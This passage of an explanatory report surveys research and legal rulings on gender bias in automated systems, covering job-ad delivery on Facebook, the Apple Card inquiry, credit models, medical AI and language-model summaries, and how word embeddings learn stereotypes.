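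2. Whenever someone in that audience opens a page with space for an ad, the platform holds an auction among all the ads that could fill it.
3. The platform gives each ad a total value, which depends on the bid, how likely people are to act on the ad, and how relevant the platform expects this user to find it.
4. The ad with the highest total value appears, and the process starts again for the next space.

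This can produce a skewed audience. Suppose an ad's value is just its bid per click multiplied by the predicted chance of a click. A garage looking for mechanics bids $2 per click and doesn't mention gender.

| | Predicted chance of a click | Value of the garage's ad | Value of the best rival ad | Who sees the garage's ad? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Different predictions: man | 2.0% | 4.0 cents | 3.0 cents | He does |
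| Different predictions: woman | 1.0% | 2.0 cents | 3.0 cents | She doesn't |
| Different prices: man | 2.0% | 4.0 cents | 3.0 cents | He does |
| Different prices: woman | 2.2% | 4.4 cents | 5.0 cents | She doesn't |

In the first two rows, the platform predicts a lower click rate for women than for men, perhaps because fewer women have clicked on similar ads. As a result, the auction in this example shows the ad to no women, even though one in a hundred would have clicked.

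In the last two rows, the woman is slightly more likely to click than the man, but other companies are bidding more for her attention. The garage is outbid by a shop that may have no interest in who becomes a mechanic. The garage could win all four auctions by doubling its bid, but its budget would run out sooner.

### Experiments with job ads

An early experiment showed a large gender gap in job advertising but not its cause. Datta, Tschantz and Datta (2015), in *Automated Experiments on Ad Privacy Settings*, used software to simulate 1,000 web users, setting half to female and half to male in Google's ad settings. All visited the same employment websites and then a news site, where the software recorded the ads. A career-coaching service's ad for jobs paying over $200,000 appeared 1,852 times to the male group and 318 times to the female group. Imana, Korolova and Heidemann (2021) point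 out in *Auditing for Discrimination in Algorithms Delivering Job Ads* that the method couldn't separate the effect of Google's algorithm from other influences, such as competing advertisers. The coaching service might also have asked Google to show the ad to men.

For *Algorithmic Bias?* (2019), Lambrecht and Tucker ran a Facebook ad for careers in science and technology in 191 countries and asked for it to be shown to both women and men. It reached over 20% more men than women. Women who saw it were more likely than men to click, so accurate click predictions would not have favored men. The gap was not due to a shortage of women on Facebook, and it was not limited to countries where few women work. The best explanation was that women, especially young women, cost advertisers more to reach.

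Ali and colleagues tested the price explanation by running the same ad, targeted at the same audience, and varying only the daily budget, from $1 to $50. Men made up over 55% of the people who saw the ad at very low budgets and under 45% at high budgets. A small employer could therefore end up with a mostly male audience just because it had less to spend.

Ali and colleagues also found evidence that the platform's predictions affect who sees an ad. They ran two ads with the same budget and target audience. The bodybuilding ad's actual audience was over 75% male, and the cosmetics ad's was over 90% female. Most of the difference came from the picture. When they swapped the pictures about six and a half hours into a run, the audiences reversed within an hour, although women's and men's click rates hadn't changed significantly.

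This suggested that Facebook was classifying the pictures automatically instead of waiting to see who clicked. To check, the researchers made pictures 98% transparent, so that people saw only a white square but software could still read the image. Among all US users, the audience was about 60% male for ads with invisible pictures of stereotypically male subjects and about 45% male for ads with stereotypically female subjects. Users couldn't see the difference between the pictures, so the platform must have chosen the audiences.

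Ads for real jobs showed the same pattern. Ads for lumber jobs reached an audience over 90% male, and ads for supermarket cashiers reached one 85% female. All the job ads ran at the same time with the same budget and targeting, so they faced the same competition, and the price of advertising to women can't explain why the share of women differed so much between jobs.

A platform could still reply that it was sending ads to qualified people, since most experienced lumberjacks are men. Imana and colleagues tested this defence by running pairs of ads for jobs that need similar qualifications but have different gender ratios. For example, Domino's and the grocery service Instacart both need delivery drivers, but Domino's drivers are mostly men and Instacart's are mostly women. The share of qualified drivers who are women should be about the same for both ads. On Facebook, the audiences still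 differed by gender in a way that qualifications could not explain. The researchers found no such difference on LinkedIn, but a skew is harder to detect there because LinkedIn doesn't report the gender of an ad's audience.

The paired ads rule out differences in qualifications as the explanation for the skew, but not differences in preferences. If more women than men would rather deliver groceries than pizza, a platform that predicts clicks accurately will produce a skewed audience. That would be reasonable for shoe ads but is much harder to defend for job ads, since a woman who would have taken the pizza job misses it because of what other women clicked.

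None of these experiments shows how many women missed a job they would have got. They also don't show that Facebook's system worked without data on gender. The advertisers never mentioned gender, but users state it in their profiles, and Meta has since conceded that its algorithm can use it.

### The decisions against Meta

That concession came in a Dutch case based on tests by the campaign group Global Witness. The group took real job listings from Indeed, gave them neutral pictures and wording, and paid to run them on Facebook for about a week, according to Anadolu Ajansı's *Meta'nın iş ilanı algoritmasındaki ayrımcılık Hollanda'da tescillendi*. MediaLaws' *Impact of Meta's policy changes on gender-based discrimination in its advertising model* reports that, across several countries, men made up 90.9% of the audience for jobs such as mechanic, and women made up 78.6% of the audience for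 jobs such as preschool teacher.

In response to an earlier complaint in the UK, Facebook told Global Witness that it tries to "serve people ads they will be most interested in". The Netherlands Institute for Human Rights found this defense insufficient and decided on February 18, 2025, that Meta's Irish subsidiary had indirectly discriminated by gender when showing job ads to Dutch users. Dotto reports in *Facebook enables gender discrimination in job ads, European human rights body rules* that Meta acknowledged that gender can be one of the algorithm's data points and did not dispute that using it can promote stereotyping.

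The complainants did not have to prove how the algorithm worked. According to their law firm, Prakken d'Oliveira, the test results created a presumption of discrimination that Meta had to rebut and did not. The institute also held that Meta has a duty to monitor its algorithm for stereotyping and neutralise any it finds. This avoids a problem outside researchers face, which is that only the platform can examine the algorithm. The institute did not find discrimination by age, although Global Witness had also reported uneven results by age.

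France's equality watchdog, the Défenseur des droits, reached a similar conclusion on October 10, 2025. It found that the system treats users "differently because of their gender", according to HCAMag's *Regulator rules that Facebook's job ads algorithm is discriminatory*. The watchdog gave Meta three months to report how it would make job ads non-discriminatory. Meta replied, "We disagree with this decision and are assessing our options" (NDTV's *Meta Rejects French Rights Watchdog's Ruling Against Algorithm*).

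Neither decision is legally binding. If the complainants sued, a Dutch court would have to consider the institute's findings. Meta argued throughout the case that the Netherlands had no jurisdiction over it. If an organisation ignores a recommendation from the French watchdog, the watchdog can order it to act by a deadline and can then publish a special report naming it, according to the Défenseur des droits' *Rapport annuel d'activité 2025* (2026). Anadolu Ajansı reviewed both cases in October 2026 and reported no change to the algorithm in response to the decisions.

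Meta has pointed to its limits on advertisers. In 2019 it settled several US lawsuits by agreeing to stop advertisers from targeting job, housing and credit ads by age, gender or postcode. It later extended similar limits to Canada and much of Europe. These limits prevent an employer from deliberately excluding women, but Ali and colleagues never asked for a male audience and still got one. The limits also stop an employer whose ad is reaching mostly men from paying to show it to more women.

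In the United States, under a 2022 settlement with the Justice Department over housing ads, Meta built a system that compares the people who have seen an ad with everyone eligible to see it, and adjusts later bids if the two groups differ too much by sex or estimated race. By the end of 2023, Meta had to keep the difference by sex to 10% or less for 91.7% of the housing ads covered. It also agreed to extend the system to job and credit ads. Imana, Shen and colleagues (2025) tested the system in *External Evaluation of Discrimination Mitigation Efforts in Meta's Ad Delivery* and found that it reduced the differences but raised the advertiser's cost for each person reached, so the same budget reached fewer people. They also built an alternative that reduced the differences at lower cost, which suggests that the extra expense came from Meta's design rather than from evening out audiences.

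Complaints about job ads have also continued in the United States. In December 2022, Real Women in Trucking (2022) asked the EEOC to investigate what it described as systemic gender and age discrimination in job advertising on Facebook.

### The Apple Card

In November 2019, the software developer David Heinemeier Hansson wrote on Twitter that Apple's new credit card had given him a credit limit 20 times his wife's, although they filed joint tax returns. Apple's co-founder Steve Wozniak said his limit was 10 times his wife's, although they shared all their accounts. Goldman Sachs, the bank that issued the card, said it didn't know applicants' gender when it made credit decisions. That was a poor defence, because a bank can still discriminate through proxies for gender, as the example of the career gap shows.

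The New York State Department of Financial Services examined data on nearly 400,000 Apple Card applicants from the state. Its *Report on Apple Card Investigation* (2021) found no unlawful discrimination. Women and men with similar credit characteristics had generally received similar results.

The couples' accounts could still be accurate. A lender can assess each applicant's own credit record, so spouses who share their money may get different limits, though many people assumed they should get the same one. If a couple's mortgage and oldest credit card are in the husband's name, he has a long history of repaying large debts and his wife may have hardly any. Using his card as an authorised user doesn't give her the same record as holding the account. The department did criticise the bank and Apple for poor customer service and for not explaining decisions clearly, which had made applicants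 suspect bias.

The investigation is much better evidence than a few tweets, but it addressed a narrower question than many people were asking, because it compared women and men with similar credit characteristics. If women have shorter credit histories because banks and husbands once kept accounts in men's names, that comparison treats the shorter history as a legitimate reason for a lower limit. The department's head noted at the time that unequal access to credit had persisted for nearly 50 years after Congress banned discrimination in lending. Goldman Sachs may have applied a lawful rule evenly to records shaped by past inequality.

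### When a ban on using gender hurts women

The Equal Credit Opportunity Act of 1974 forbids US lenders from considering an applicant's sex. Congress passed it when banks commonly refused to lend to a married woman without her husband's signature. When lenders use a statistical model, however, the ban may put women at a disadvantage, because women in some markets repay more reliably than men with otherwise similar applications.

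Suppose 1,000 women and 1,000 men have identical incomes and credit files, but 4% of the women and 8% of the men will default. A lender that can use gender will estimate the risk of default at 4% for the women and 8% for the men, while one banned from using it will estimate 6% for everyone. If the lender rejects anyone whose risk is above 5%, the ban causes it to reject all the women and doesn't help the men, who would be rejected anyway. If the cut-off is 7%, the ban helps the men, because the lender accepts everyone.

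In *Anti-Discrimination Laws, Artificial Intelligence, and Gender Bias* (2022), Kelley, Ovchinnikov and colleagues used data from a lender whose female customers defaulted less often than its male ones. They built credit models under several sets of rules, ranging from free use of gender to a ban on collecting it. Banning the use of gender substantially increased discrimination against women and slightly reduced the lender's profits. In *The Law of Equal Opportunities or Unintended Consequences?* (2019), Andreeva and Matuszyk studied car loans at a European bank and found that removing gender from the model barely changed its accuracy but changed the shares of women and men it would accept.

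These simulations used data on particular lenders' customers, so they can't show that bans generally hurt women, but they do disprove the assumption that ignoring gender must be neutral or better for women. Kelley and colleagues also found that a lender without gender data could reduce discrimination by estimating each applicant's gender and using the estimates to build its model. The estimates would rely on the same kind of proxies that let a biased model penalise women.

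### Should the system know?

There are good reasons to hide gender from the people or software making a decision. A rule against using gender is easy to understand, and it protects individuals from being judged by their group's average. In the loan example, 92% of the men would have repaid, and a lender that uses gender rejects them all because the other 8% would have defaulted. Hiding gender also works against a recruiter who reacts to a woman's name, if little else in the file reveals her gender. It works much less well with software that can combine hundreds of clues.

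Drage and Mackereth (2022) argue in *Does AI Debias Recruitment?* that gender is part of a system of power that affects which opportunities people get and how others interpret their behaviour, rather than an attribute that can be removed to leave a neutral person. On this view, leftover clues are only part of the problem with deleting gender. An employer's idea of a good candidate may come from a workplace that men built, so a score for "personality" can be gendered even if nobody can work out the candidate's gender from it.

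They studied the marketing of hiring tools, not the tools' decisions, so they can't show that any particular product treated women worse. But they found contradictions in the sales material. Censia, a recruitment platform, offered an anonymous mode that hid candidates' gender but also switched off its "Gender diversity" filter, so recruiters couldn't hide gender and look for women at the same time. Retorio, which analyses video interviews, described its models as "blind" to gender. Yet it also said it compared men's and women's average scores, which requires knowing who is a man and who is a woman, and would adjust the data if it found significant differences.

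Whatever its merits, Retorio's procedure suggests that part of the dispute can be resolved by distinguishing the stages at which an organisation uses gender. It can keep gender in a separate file and use it only to check results, as Bommasani and colleagues did with the pymetrics records. It can use gender while building a model, to even out the results, and then score applicants without it, as pymetrics itself did. Or it can use gender in each decision. Objections about judging individuals by their group apply most strongly to using gender in each decision and hardly at all to checking results, which is necessary to know whether hiding gender has worked.

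Using gender to correct a model is more contentious. A correction that raises some women's scores may lower some men's, and US law may treat it as disparate treatment if it changes individual decisions because of sex. Dutch regulators have been more willing to require corrections. In a 2023 case about ethnicity, the Netherlands Institute for Human Rights decided that the dating app Breeze could and must adjust its matching algorithm to prevent discrimination (de Jonge and Zuiderveen Borgesius, 2025, *Digital Discrimination in Dating Apps and the Dutch Breeze case*).

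The evidence from ads and loans supports at least recording gender for testing, with strict limits on who can see it. Outside mortgage lending, US lenders generally may not ask applicants their sex, so a card issuer that wants to check its own model often has to guess applicants' sex from their first names. Applicants may reasonably fear that an employer or bank will misuse the information, and many will decline to give it, so the records will have gaps, as pymetrics' records did.

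## Does medical AI serve women less well?

Some medical AI models miss more disease in women than in men, but others do worse on men. The gap can also reverse when researchers test the same kind of model on another hospital's patients. Leaving women out of the training data makes X-ray models less accurate for women. Including equal numbers of women and men helps but doesn't always close the gap, partly because medical records reflect how doctors treated the patients.

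Medicine also differs from hiring and lending in that a system often has good reason to use a patient's sex. Women and men differ in their bodies and in the diseases they tend to get, and a model that ignored this could harm both.

### Changing the sex ratio on purpose

Many collections of medical images record each patient's sex, so researchers can choose whose images a model learns from and compare the results. *Gender imbalance in medical imaging datasets produces biased classifiers for computer-aided diagnosis* (Larrazabal, Nieto and colleagues, 2020) did this with two public collections of chest X-rays. One, from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), has 112,120 images of 30,805 patients, and 56.5% of the images show men. The other, CheXpert, has 224,316 images of 65,240 patients, about 60% of them men.

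The researchers trained models to detect conditions such as pneumonia and pneumothorax (a collapsed lung), using training sets in which 0%, 25%, 50%, 75% or 100% of the images were of women. They kept the number of images constant and had each disease appear equally often in women's and men's images. They tested each model on women and men separately, and repeated the comparison between all-male and all-female training 20 times with different random selections.

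They measured accuracy by the AUC, the chance that a model gives a randomly chosen patient with the disease a higher score than a randomly chosen patient without it. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect model gives 1.

Models trained on images of only one sex did worse on the other. Even when one sex made up 25% of the training images, average accuracy for that sex was significantly lower than with balanced data. A model trained on equal numbers of men and women did about as well on each sex as a model trained on that sex alone.

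The experiment by Larrazabal and colleagues is strong evidence that leaving a group out can cause errors, because it changed the sex ratio and held everything else fixed. It is weaker evidence about the two image collections as they stand, because women account for 40% or more of the images in both, and the experiment didn't test any share of women between 25% and 50%.

*Developing deep learning-based strategies to predict the risk of hepatocellular carcinoma* reports the same pattern in medical records. A model trained on men's records to predict liver cancer had an AUC of 0.927 for men but 0.834 for women. In another test, a model trained on women's records had an AUC of 0.838 for women but 0.773 for men. Training on both sexes worked best. The all-male case is realistic, since 94.4% of the patients in one earlier study of liver-cancer risk were men.

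### Why balance isn't always enough

Weng, Bigdeli and colleagues (2023), in *Are Sex-based Physiological Differences the Cause of Gender Bias*, used the same two X-ray collections to test whether models always perform better on the sex with more training images, as they should if unequal numbers were the whole explanation. They used one image per patient, because some patients had more than 100 and could dominate the results. For most combinations of disease and collection, models did not consistently perform better on the majority sex. Models detected pneumothorax better in men in the NIH images, even when trained only on women, but better in women in CheXpert.

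One suggested cause was that breast tissue obscures part of the lungs. But when Weng and colleagues cropped out the lower two-fifths of every image, leaving only the area above the breasts, the gap remained. The reversal between collections also counts against a purely anatomical explanation, since anatomy should affect every collection in the same way.

The researchers then trained models to detect pneumothorax on one collection and tested them on the other. Large gaps between the sexes appeared only when they tested on NIH images, whichever collection the model was trained on. At least part of the problem must therefore lie in the NIH images or their labels. A computer program had produced the labels from doctors' reports, and such programs can misread "no change from previous" as meaning that the patient is healthy. If such mistakes are more common for one sex, a model can look worse on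 that sex even when its answers are right.

Another possible explanation is shortcut learning, in which a model relies on something that accompanies a disease instead of the disease itself. For example, it might learn to spot the tube that doctors insert to treat a collapsed lung, and then miss patients who haven't been treated yet. If men and women in a dataset differ in how often they have the tube, the shortcut will work better for one sex. *Slicing Through Bias* (2024) notes that chest X-ray models are prone to shortcuts and that the gaps between the sexes were still unexplained.

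*When does Subgroup Balance Matter?* (Alloula, Jones and colleagues, 2025) proposes that a group's share of the data matters more when a model represents that group very differently from others. If a model already represents women's and men's images in much the same way, what it learns from men carries over to women, and adding women changes little. In tests on X-rays, skin photos and online comments, some groups gained nothing from a larger share of the data. These tests were less extreme than Larrazabal and colleagues', though, because each model had first trained on a random sample that included every group. The results show when extra images of a group are worth collecting, but they don't show that a developer can safely leave a group out.

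### Missed liver disease

A model can miss diagnoses much more often in one sex than in the other even when its overall accuracy looks similar for both. Straw and Wu (2022), in *Investigating for bias in healthcare algorithms*, rebuilt four common types of model that predict liver disease from blood tests. The data came from 583 patients in India, 142 of them women. The table shows the gaps between the sexes in percentage points, before and after Straw and Wu balanced the training data.

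| Type of model | Missed cases, original data | Missed cases, balanced data | False alarms, original data | False alarms, balanced data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random forest | Women +21.0 | Women +12.9 | Men +7.4 | Men +11.7 |
| Logistic regression | Women +24.1 | Women +29.2 | Men +18.2 | Men +19.7 |
| Naive Bayes | Women +19.3 | Women +19.8 | Men +8.2 | Men +8.9 |
| Support vector machine | Women +2.6 | Men +4.6 | Men +7.4 | Men +13.5 |

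On the original data, three of the four models were slightly more accurate overall for women, but all four missed a larger share of ill women than of ill men. As with Face++'s gender classifier, a badly placed cut-off could explain part of this gap. The gaps in AUC, which doesn't depend on a cut-off, were much smaller, at 7 points or less on the original data. A lower cut-off for women might therefore have prevented many of the missed cases, but it would also have caused more false alarms.

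The numbers are uncertain because the dataset is small. Each test set held about 43 women, about 28 of whom had liver disease, so a gap of 21 percentage points amounts to about six women. Straw and Wu ran every experiment 100 times, but each run reshuffled the same 142 women.

Straw and Wu's balanced data also don't cleanly test the effect of balancing the sexes. They had no more records of real women to add, so they used software that invents records by blending those of similar patients. This raised the number of women to 595, but most of the invented records were of healthy women. The share of women with liver disease fell from 65% to 31%, while the share of men with it was 54%. A model trained on these data could have learned to treat being female as a sign of good health, and so missed more women with the disease. When Straw and Wu used software to pick the most useful predictors in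 the balanced data, sex ranked in the top two. They suggest a biological reason, but the invented records could explain it just as well.

### Biology and medical records

Straw and Wu point to real differences between the sexes in liver tests. Blood markers of liver damage can be lower in women, so a single threshold may miss disease in women. Suppose a marker averages 20 in healthy women and 30 in healthy men, and liver disease adds 15 in both. A cut-off of 40 catches the typical sick man, at 45, but misses the typical sick woman, at 35. A model given the patient's sex can use different cut-offs for women and men.

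Other differences in the data come from how doctors treated patients. Straw and Wu cite research finding that doctors are less likely to suspect alcohol abuse in women, and that women often have more severe alcohol-related liver disease. *International perspective on healthcare provider gender bias in musculoskeletal pain management*, a review of research on pain care, found that clinicians tended to see women's pain as less credible, less urgent and more emotional than men's, although one study it covered found that clinicians believed women. If a doctor writes "anxious" where another would have ordered a scan, the record contains that judgement but not the scan result that could have corrected it.

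A model can copy such a difference and still pass its tests. Suppose 100 women and 100 men have a disease, and doctors diagnose 60 of the women and 80 of the men. The records then list 40 sick women and 20 sick men as healthy. A model that reproduces the records perfectly will seem to make no errors for either sex, but it will miss twice as many women as men. Adding more women from the same hospitals to balance the data won't help, because their records will also contain missed diagnoses. If women are diagnosed only once the disease is advanced, the model will also have few examples of its early stages in women.

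Records can also lack the information that matters most for women. *Artificial intelligence predicts sex-specific risk of metabolic dysfunction-associated steatotic liver disease* reports that training separate models for women and men to predict fatty liver disease improved predictions for men, but those for women remained poor. It notes that datasets have historically left out hormonal and reproductive risk factors. Adding more women's records would not fix this if they left out the same factors.

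Making a model ignore sex doesn't solve the problem either. *Are demographically invariant models and representations in medical imaging fair?* (2023) argues that sex affects medical images in many ways, and that forcing a model to represent women and men identically can erase differences it needs for a diagnosis. Developers have to decide which differences to keep, and they often can't tell from the records alone which ones are biological. Testing everyone, whether or not a doctor suspected the disease, would provide much better evidence.

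### Summaries of care records

Rickman (2025), in *Evaluating gender bias in large language models in long-term care*, audited four language models using descriptions of the needs of 617 older people that social workers had written for a London council. He used Meta's Llama 3 to make a copy of each description with the person's sex swapped, and discarded pairs with any other difference he could detect. The four models then summarised both versions.

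Llama 3's summaries showed no difference between women and men on any measure, but Google's Gemma used about 5% more words about physical health for men and 8% more about mental health. It also called men's medical histories "complex" more often, and described men as "unable" to do something 373 times, compared with 276 for women. In one pair of summaries, the man's named delirium, a chest infection and Covid-19, while the woman's referred to "subsequent health complications". Gemma hardly ever invented illnesses for the men, so the difference came mainly from omissions in the women's summaries.

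Gemma's summaries of women's records had a more positive tone than its summaries of men's. By one common measure this favours women, but in social care it can put them at a disadvantage, because councils allocate services according to need. A manager who reads that a woman is coping well "despite" her limitations may give her less help, or give it later, than a man with the same problems.

Rickman didn't measure any such decisions, and he notes that an in-person assessment should correct some first impressions. But there is evidence that AI summaries can influence their readers. For *The MedPerturb Dataset* (Gourabathina, Hao and colleagues, 2025), 36 medical students read cases in different formats. They recommended that the patient manage at home over 30% more often after reading a summary of an AI-simulated conversation with the patient than after reading the original case. The experiment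 didn't compare summaries of women and men, so it supports only one step of Rickman's argument.

His results cover short texts and small models from 2024. They don't show which summarising tools councils use now, or that every version of Gemma behaves this way.

### Advice to patients

In *The Medium is the Message* (Gourabathina, Gerych and colleagues, 2025), researchers at MIT changed the wording of patients' messages without changing the medical facts. They swapped or removed signs of gender, added typos or extra spaces, or made the language more hesitant or more colourful. They asked four language models, including GPT-4, whether the patient should manage at home, visit a clinician, or receive a test or other resource. Because a model may give different answers to the same message, they counted only changes in advice beyond that variation.

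Colourful language had the largest effect, changing the advice about managing at home in an additional 12.9% of cases. Swapping gender changed it in 7.8%, typos in 7.0% and extra spaces in 6.4%. Much of the effect of swapping gender may therefore be general instability rather than a response to gender itself.

The changes affected the advice given to women and men differently. After most of them, the models were more likely to wrongly advise women against seeing a clinician. Advice about managing at home varied more for men, but the models wrongly told women to stay at home more often. MIT News' *LLMs factor in unrelated information when recommending medical treatments* reports about 7% more errors for female patients, but in the paper that figure is an example from messages with extra spaces, not an overall rate. The women and men compared also had different complaints, which could explain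 some of the gap.

MedPerturb reported that changes to gender and style affected models more than medical students. This is hard to judge because the measure it used, mutual information, is close to zero for anyone who nearly always gives the same answer, even if the changes never alter their answers. The models almost never recommended managing at home, so they could have scored badly because they were cautious.

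### Newer models

The 2026 studies suggest that sex affects some newer models' advice, but not that it consistently disadvantages women. For *Evaluating the Presence of Sex Bias in Clinical Reasoning* (2026), Tsintsiper, Wong and colleagues wrote 50 cases in which the patient's sex should not affect the initial diagnosis. When they changed only the sex, the models' lists of five likely diagnoses differed by at least one item in 58% to 78% of cases. Some of these differences must be random, because the lists differed more when the researchers raised the setting that makes answers more random. They don't report how often two lists for the same sex differed, so the share caused by sex is unknown.

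Tsintsiper and colleagues also had the models guess the sex of patients whose cases didn't mention it. For psychiatric cases, every model guessed "female" every time. Depression and anxiety are only about 1.5 to 2 times as common in women as in men, so the researchers attribute this to a stereotype rather than to prevalence. But, as in Rozado's hiring test, a forced choice can turn a slight leaning into a unanimous answer. When ChatGPT was given the option not to answer, it declined every time.

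*ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* (Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues, 2026) more directly tests what real users receive. It examined the health service that OpenAI launched in January 2026. The researchers wrote 60 cases and collected 960 answers by varying the patient's sex, race and other factors. Sex had no significant effect on how urgently the service told people to seek care, but the estimates were too imprecise to rule out an important difference. For patients in general, the service recommended care that was not urgent enough in 52% of answers about emergencies. Those answers came from only two conditions, a severe asthma attack and a complication of diabetes, and the service made no such errors in a further test of four textbook emergencies such as stroke.

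Studies with enough data can detect very small effects of a patient's sex. *Demographic prompt cues shift clinical recommendations in multimodal large language models*, an audit of 25,380 assessments of dental X-rays, found that Claude Sonnet 4.6 rated women's outlook 0.043 points better than men's on a five-point scale. Gemini 2.5 Flash rated women's outlook slightly worse, and GPT-5.4 showed no effect of sex.

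### What happens to patients

None of these experiments followed patients to see whether a model's error delayed a woman's treatment or made her illness worse. A doctor may catch the error, or may trust the model and skip a test. The outcome also depends on how good care was before the model was introduced. A tool that misses 15% of sick women and 10% of sick men is biased against women, but it could still save women's lives if doctors working alone miss 30% of sick women.

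To find out whether a medical AI tool serves women less well, hospitals would need to compare women and men treated with and without it, and follow them all long enough to find the illnesses that both the doctors and the software missed. Counting only the diagnoses already in hospital records would leave out women whose illnesses the doctors had missed.

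## How do models learn gender stereotypes from data?

Models learn gender stereotypes by learning which words and images tend to occur together. Some of these patterns accurately reflect who does which job, and some come from distorted portrayals, such as online images that make women in a job look younger than they actually are. A model can also exaggerate a pattern in its data, because it is right more often when it always guesses the more common answer. Later training can weaken or reverse a stereotype, so current systems don't all lean the same way.

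### From neighbouring words to stereotypes

Word embeddings, a technique older than today's language models, show most clearly how models learn gender stereotypes from data. A word embedding represents a word as a list of numbers, and words used in similar contexts have similar lists. One common method counts how often words appear within a few words of each other in a huge amount of text, then compresses the counts into a few hundred numbers per word.

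A toy version needs only three context words. Suppose the computer finds these counts:

| | Times near "hospital" | Times near "mother" | Times near "football" |
|---|---|---|---|
| nurse | 6 | 3 | 1 |
| she | 2 | 6 | 2 |
| he | 2 | 2 | 6 |

Each row is a word's list of numbers. Cosine similarity, the measure in Wilson and Caliskan's résumé rankings, compares two lists u and v:

cos(u, v) = (u · v) ÷ (‖u‖ × ‖v‖)

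The top part multiplies the matching entries and adds up the results. The bottom part multiplies the lengths of the lists, where a list's length is the square root of the sum of its squared entries. For the words in the table:

- "nurse" and "she": (6×2 + 3×6 + 1×2) ÷ (√46 × √44) = 32 ÷ 45.0 = 0.71
- "nurse" and "he": (6×2 + 3×2 + 1×6) ÷ (√46 × √44) = 24 ÷ 45.0 = 0.53

"Nurse" is nearer to "she" because both words often appear near "mother", although the table doesn't record how often they appear together. This indirect link matters because direct counts can mislead. Bolukbasi, Chang and colleagues (2016), in *Man is to Computer Programmer as Woman is to Homemaker?*, point out that the phrase "male nurse" is several times more common than "female nurse", since writers rarely mention what readers already assume. Counting only such phrases would suggest that most nurses are men.

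Bolukbasi and colleagues examined an embedding that was trained on Google News articles and represents each of 3 million words and phrases with 300 numbers. In such embeddings, the difference between the numbers for "man" and "woman" is about the same as the difference between those for "king" and "queen", so a computer can calculate that man is to king as woman is to queen. The same arithmetic gave "homemaker" as the answer to "man is to computer programmer as woman is to what?" The occupations closest to "she" were homemaker, nurse and receptionist, and those closest to "he" were maestro, skipper and protégé.

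Most of the analogies were less objectionable than the famous homemaker one. When the researchers had a program generate 150 word pairs analogous to "she" and "he", at least five of ten raters saw a gender stereotype in 29 of them and rated 72 as appropriate, such as "queen" and "king".

Caliskan, Bryson and Narayanan (2017), in *Semantics derived automatically from language corpora contain human-like biases*, borrowed their tests from psychology. In the Implicit Association Test, people sort words into pairs of categories as fast as they can, and they are faster when a pairing matches their existing associations. Caliskan and colleagues replaced reaction times with cosine similarity. To find out whether a word leans female or male, they calculated:

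lean = average similarity to female words − average similarity to male words

In the embedding, women's names were closer to words about family, and men's names to words about careers. Female words were closer to the arts than to mathematics or science. The embedding reproduced every human association the researchers tested, including harmless ones, such as flowers being more pleasant than insects. Gender stereotypes therefore need no special explanation, because a computer learns them the same way it learns everything else about the meaning of words.

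The researchers also compared the gender lean of 50 occupation words with the percentage of US workers in each occupation who were women in 2015. The correlation was 0.90, where 1 would be a perfect match, although nobody had given the computer any employment statistics. *Biased Embeddings from Wild Data* (2018) reports a weaker correlation of 0.57 for 62 occupations in the United Kingdom.

### Three faults that data can have

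People who blame "biased data" may mean one of three things, each of which calls for a different remedy. The data may contain too few examples of a group, accurately record an unequal world, or portray the world as more unequal than it is.

The X-ray models that learned only from men lacked examples of women, and examples can be scarce even in very large collections of text. Caliskan and colleagues used an embedding trained on about 840 billion words from the web, but had to drop some African American names from their tests because the names appeared too rarely. Collecting more examples can fix this shortage.

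Collecting more examples doesn't remove a stereotype when the data accurately records an unequal world. About 87% of registered nurses in the United States are women, so a model that associates nursing with women has learned something true. The association does harm if the model marks down a man who applies for a nursing job. *Semantics derived automatically from language corpora necessarily contain human biases* (Caliskan-Islam, Bryson and Narayanan, 2016), an earlier draft of the paper on embeddings, argues that a prejudice differs from other learned patterns only in its harmful consequences. If that is right, no calculation on the text alone can distinguish prejudices from other patterns, and people have to decide which uses of a true association are acceptable.

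Distorted portrayals are harder to detect, because somebody has to compare the data with the world. Garg, Schiebinger and colleagues (2017), in *Word Embeddings Quantify 100 Years of Gender and Ethnic Stereotypes*, made this comparison for occupations. They used the real share of women in each occupation and a score for how strongly people stereotyped it as women's or men's work. Each measure on its own predicted how strongly the Google News embedding associated the occupation with women. In a statistical model that included both, the stereotype score still predicted this association, but the real share of women no longer added anything significant.

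An embedding that follows stereotypes about jobs could also produce the 0.90 correlation with employment statistics, because those stereotypes overlap heavily with the facts. It may still be wrong about the jobs where the stereotypes and the facts differ.

Garg and colleagues also compared embeddings trained on text from each decade of the 20th century. The adjectives most associated with women in 1910 included "charming", "placid" and "delicate". By 1990 they included "maternal", "caring" and "emotional". The average association between occupations and men weakened from the 1950s to the 1990s, as more women entered those occupations. A model trained on old books may therefore learn stereotypes that have since faded, even if the books were typical of their time.

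### How old are women online?

Researchers can check online portrayals of age for distortion by comparing them with official statistics. Guilbeault, Delecourt and Desikan (2025), in *Age and gender distortion in online media and large language models*, analysed about 1.4 million images and videos from Google, Wikipedia, IMDb, Flickr and YouTube. They found that women consistently appeared younger than men online, although there was no clear age difference between women and men in the US workforce.

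The largest age gaps were among celebrities, whose true ages the researchers knew. Women were on average 6.5 years younger than men in pictures on the film site IMDb, and 5.35 years younger in a set of Google images of celebrities. Those pictures may accurately show whom the film industry employs, but they are misleading when a model generalizes from them to all women.

Guilbeault and colleagues also compared Google images of ordinary jobs with census data. In production and service industries, women were older than men in every census year they examined, but Google's images showed men as older. This is better evidence of distortion than the celebrity pictures, although the census figures covered whole industries rather than single occupations. Men were also more likely to look older than women in images of high-status jobs, but the correlation was weak, at about 0.1.

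The researchers then tested whether ChatGPT made similar assumptions. In June 2024 they had it write 34,560 résumés for 54 occupations, using women's and men's names matched for popularity, ethnicity and the age they suggested. Compared with the men's résumés, the women's described applicants who were 1.6 years younger, had graduated 1.3 years more recently and had 0.92 years less relevant experience.

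The age gap looks like a distortion, since working women are no younger than working men. The experience gap is harder to classify, because women may have had longer career breaks than men of the same age, and the census figures don't record experience. In either case, a woman who asks for a draft résumé and doesn't check it carefully may undersell herself.

When ChatGPT scored the résumés from 1 to 100, it gave older applicants higher scores, and age helped men slightly more than women. Ten extra years raised a man's score by about 0.4 points more than a woman's. Young women scored higher than young men, so the pattern favoured only older men.

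### Why a model exaggerates its data

A model can produce a more extreme pattern than the one it learned from. Suppose a program has to say whether the person in each picture of cooking is a woman or a man, and 67% of the people in its training pictures are women. Some new pictures are too dark for it to tell. If it answers "woman" for all of these, it will be right 67% of the time. If it instead answers "woman" at random 67% of the time and "man" 33% of the time, it will preserve the original split but be right less often:

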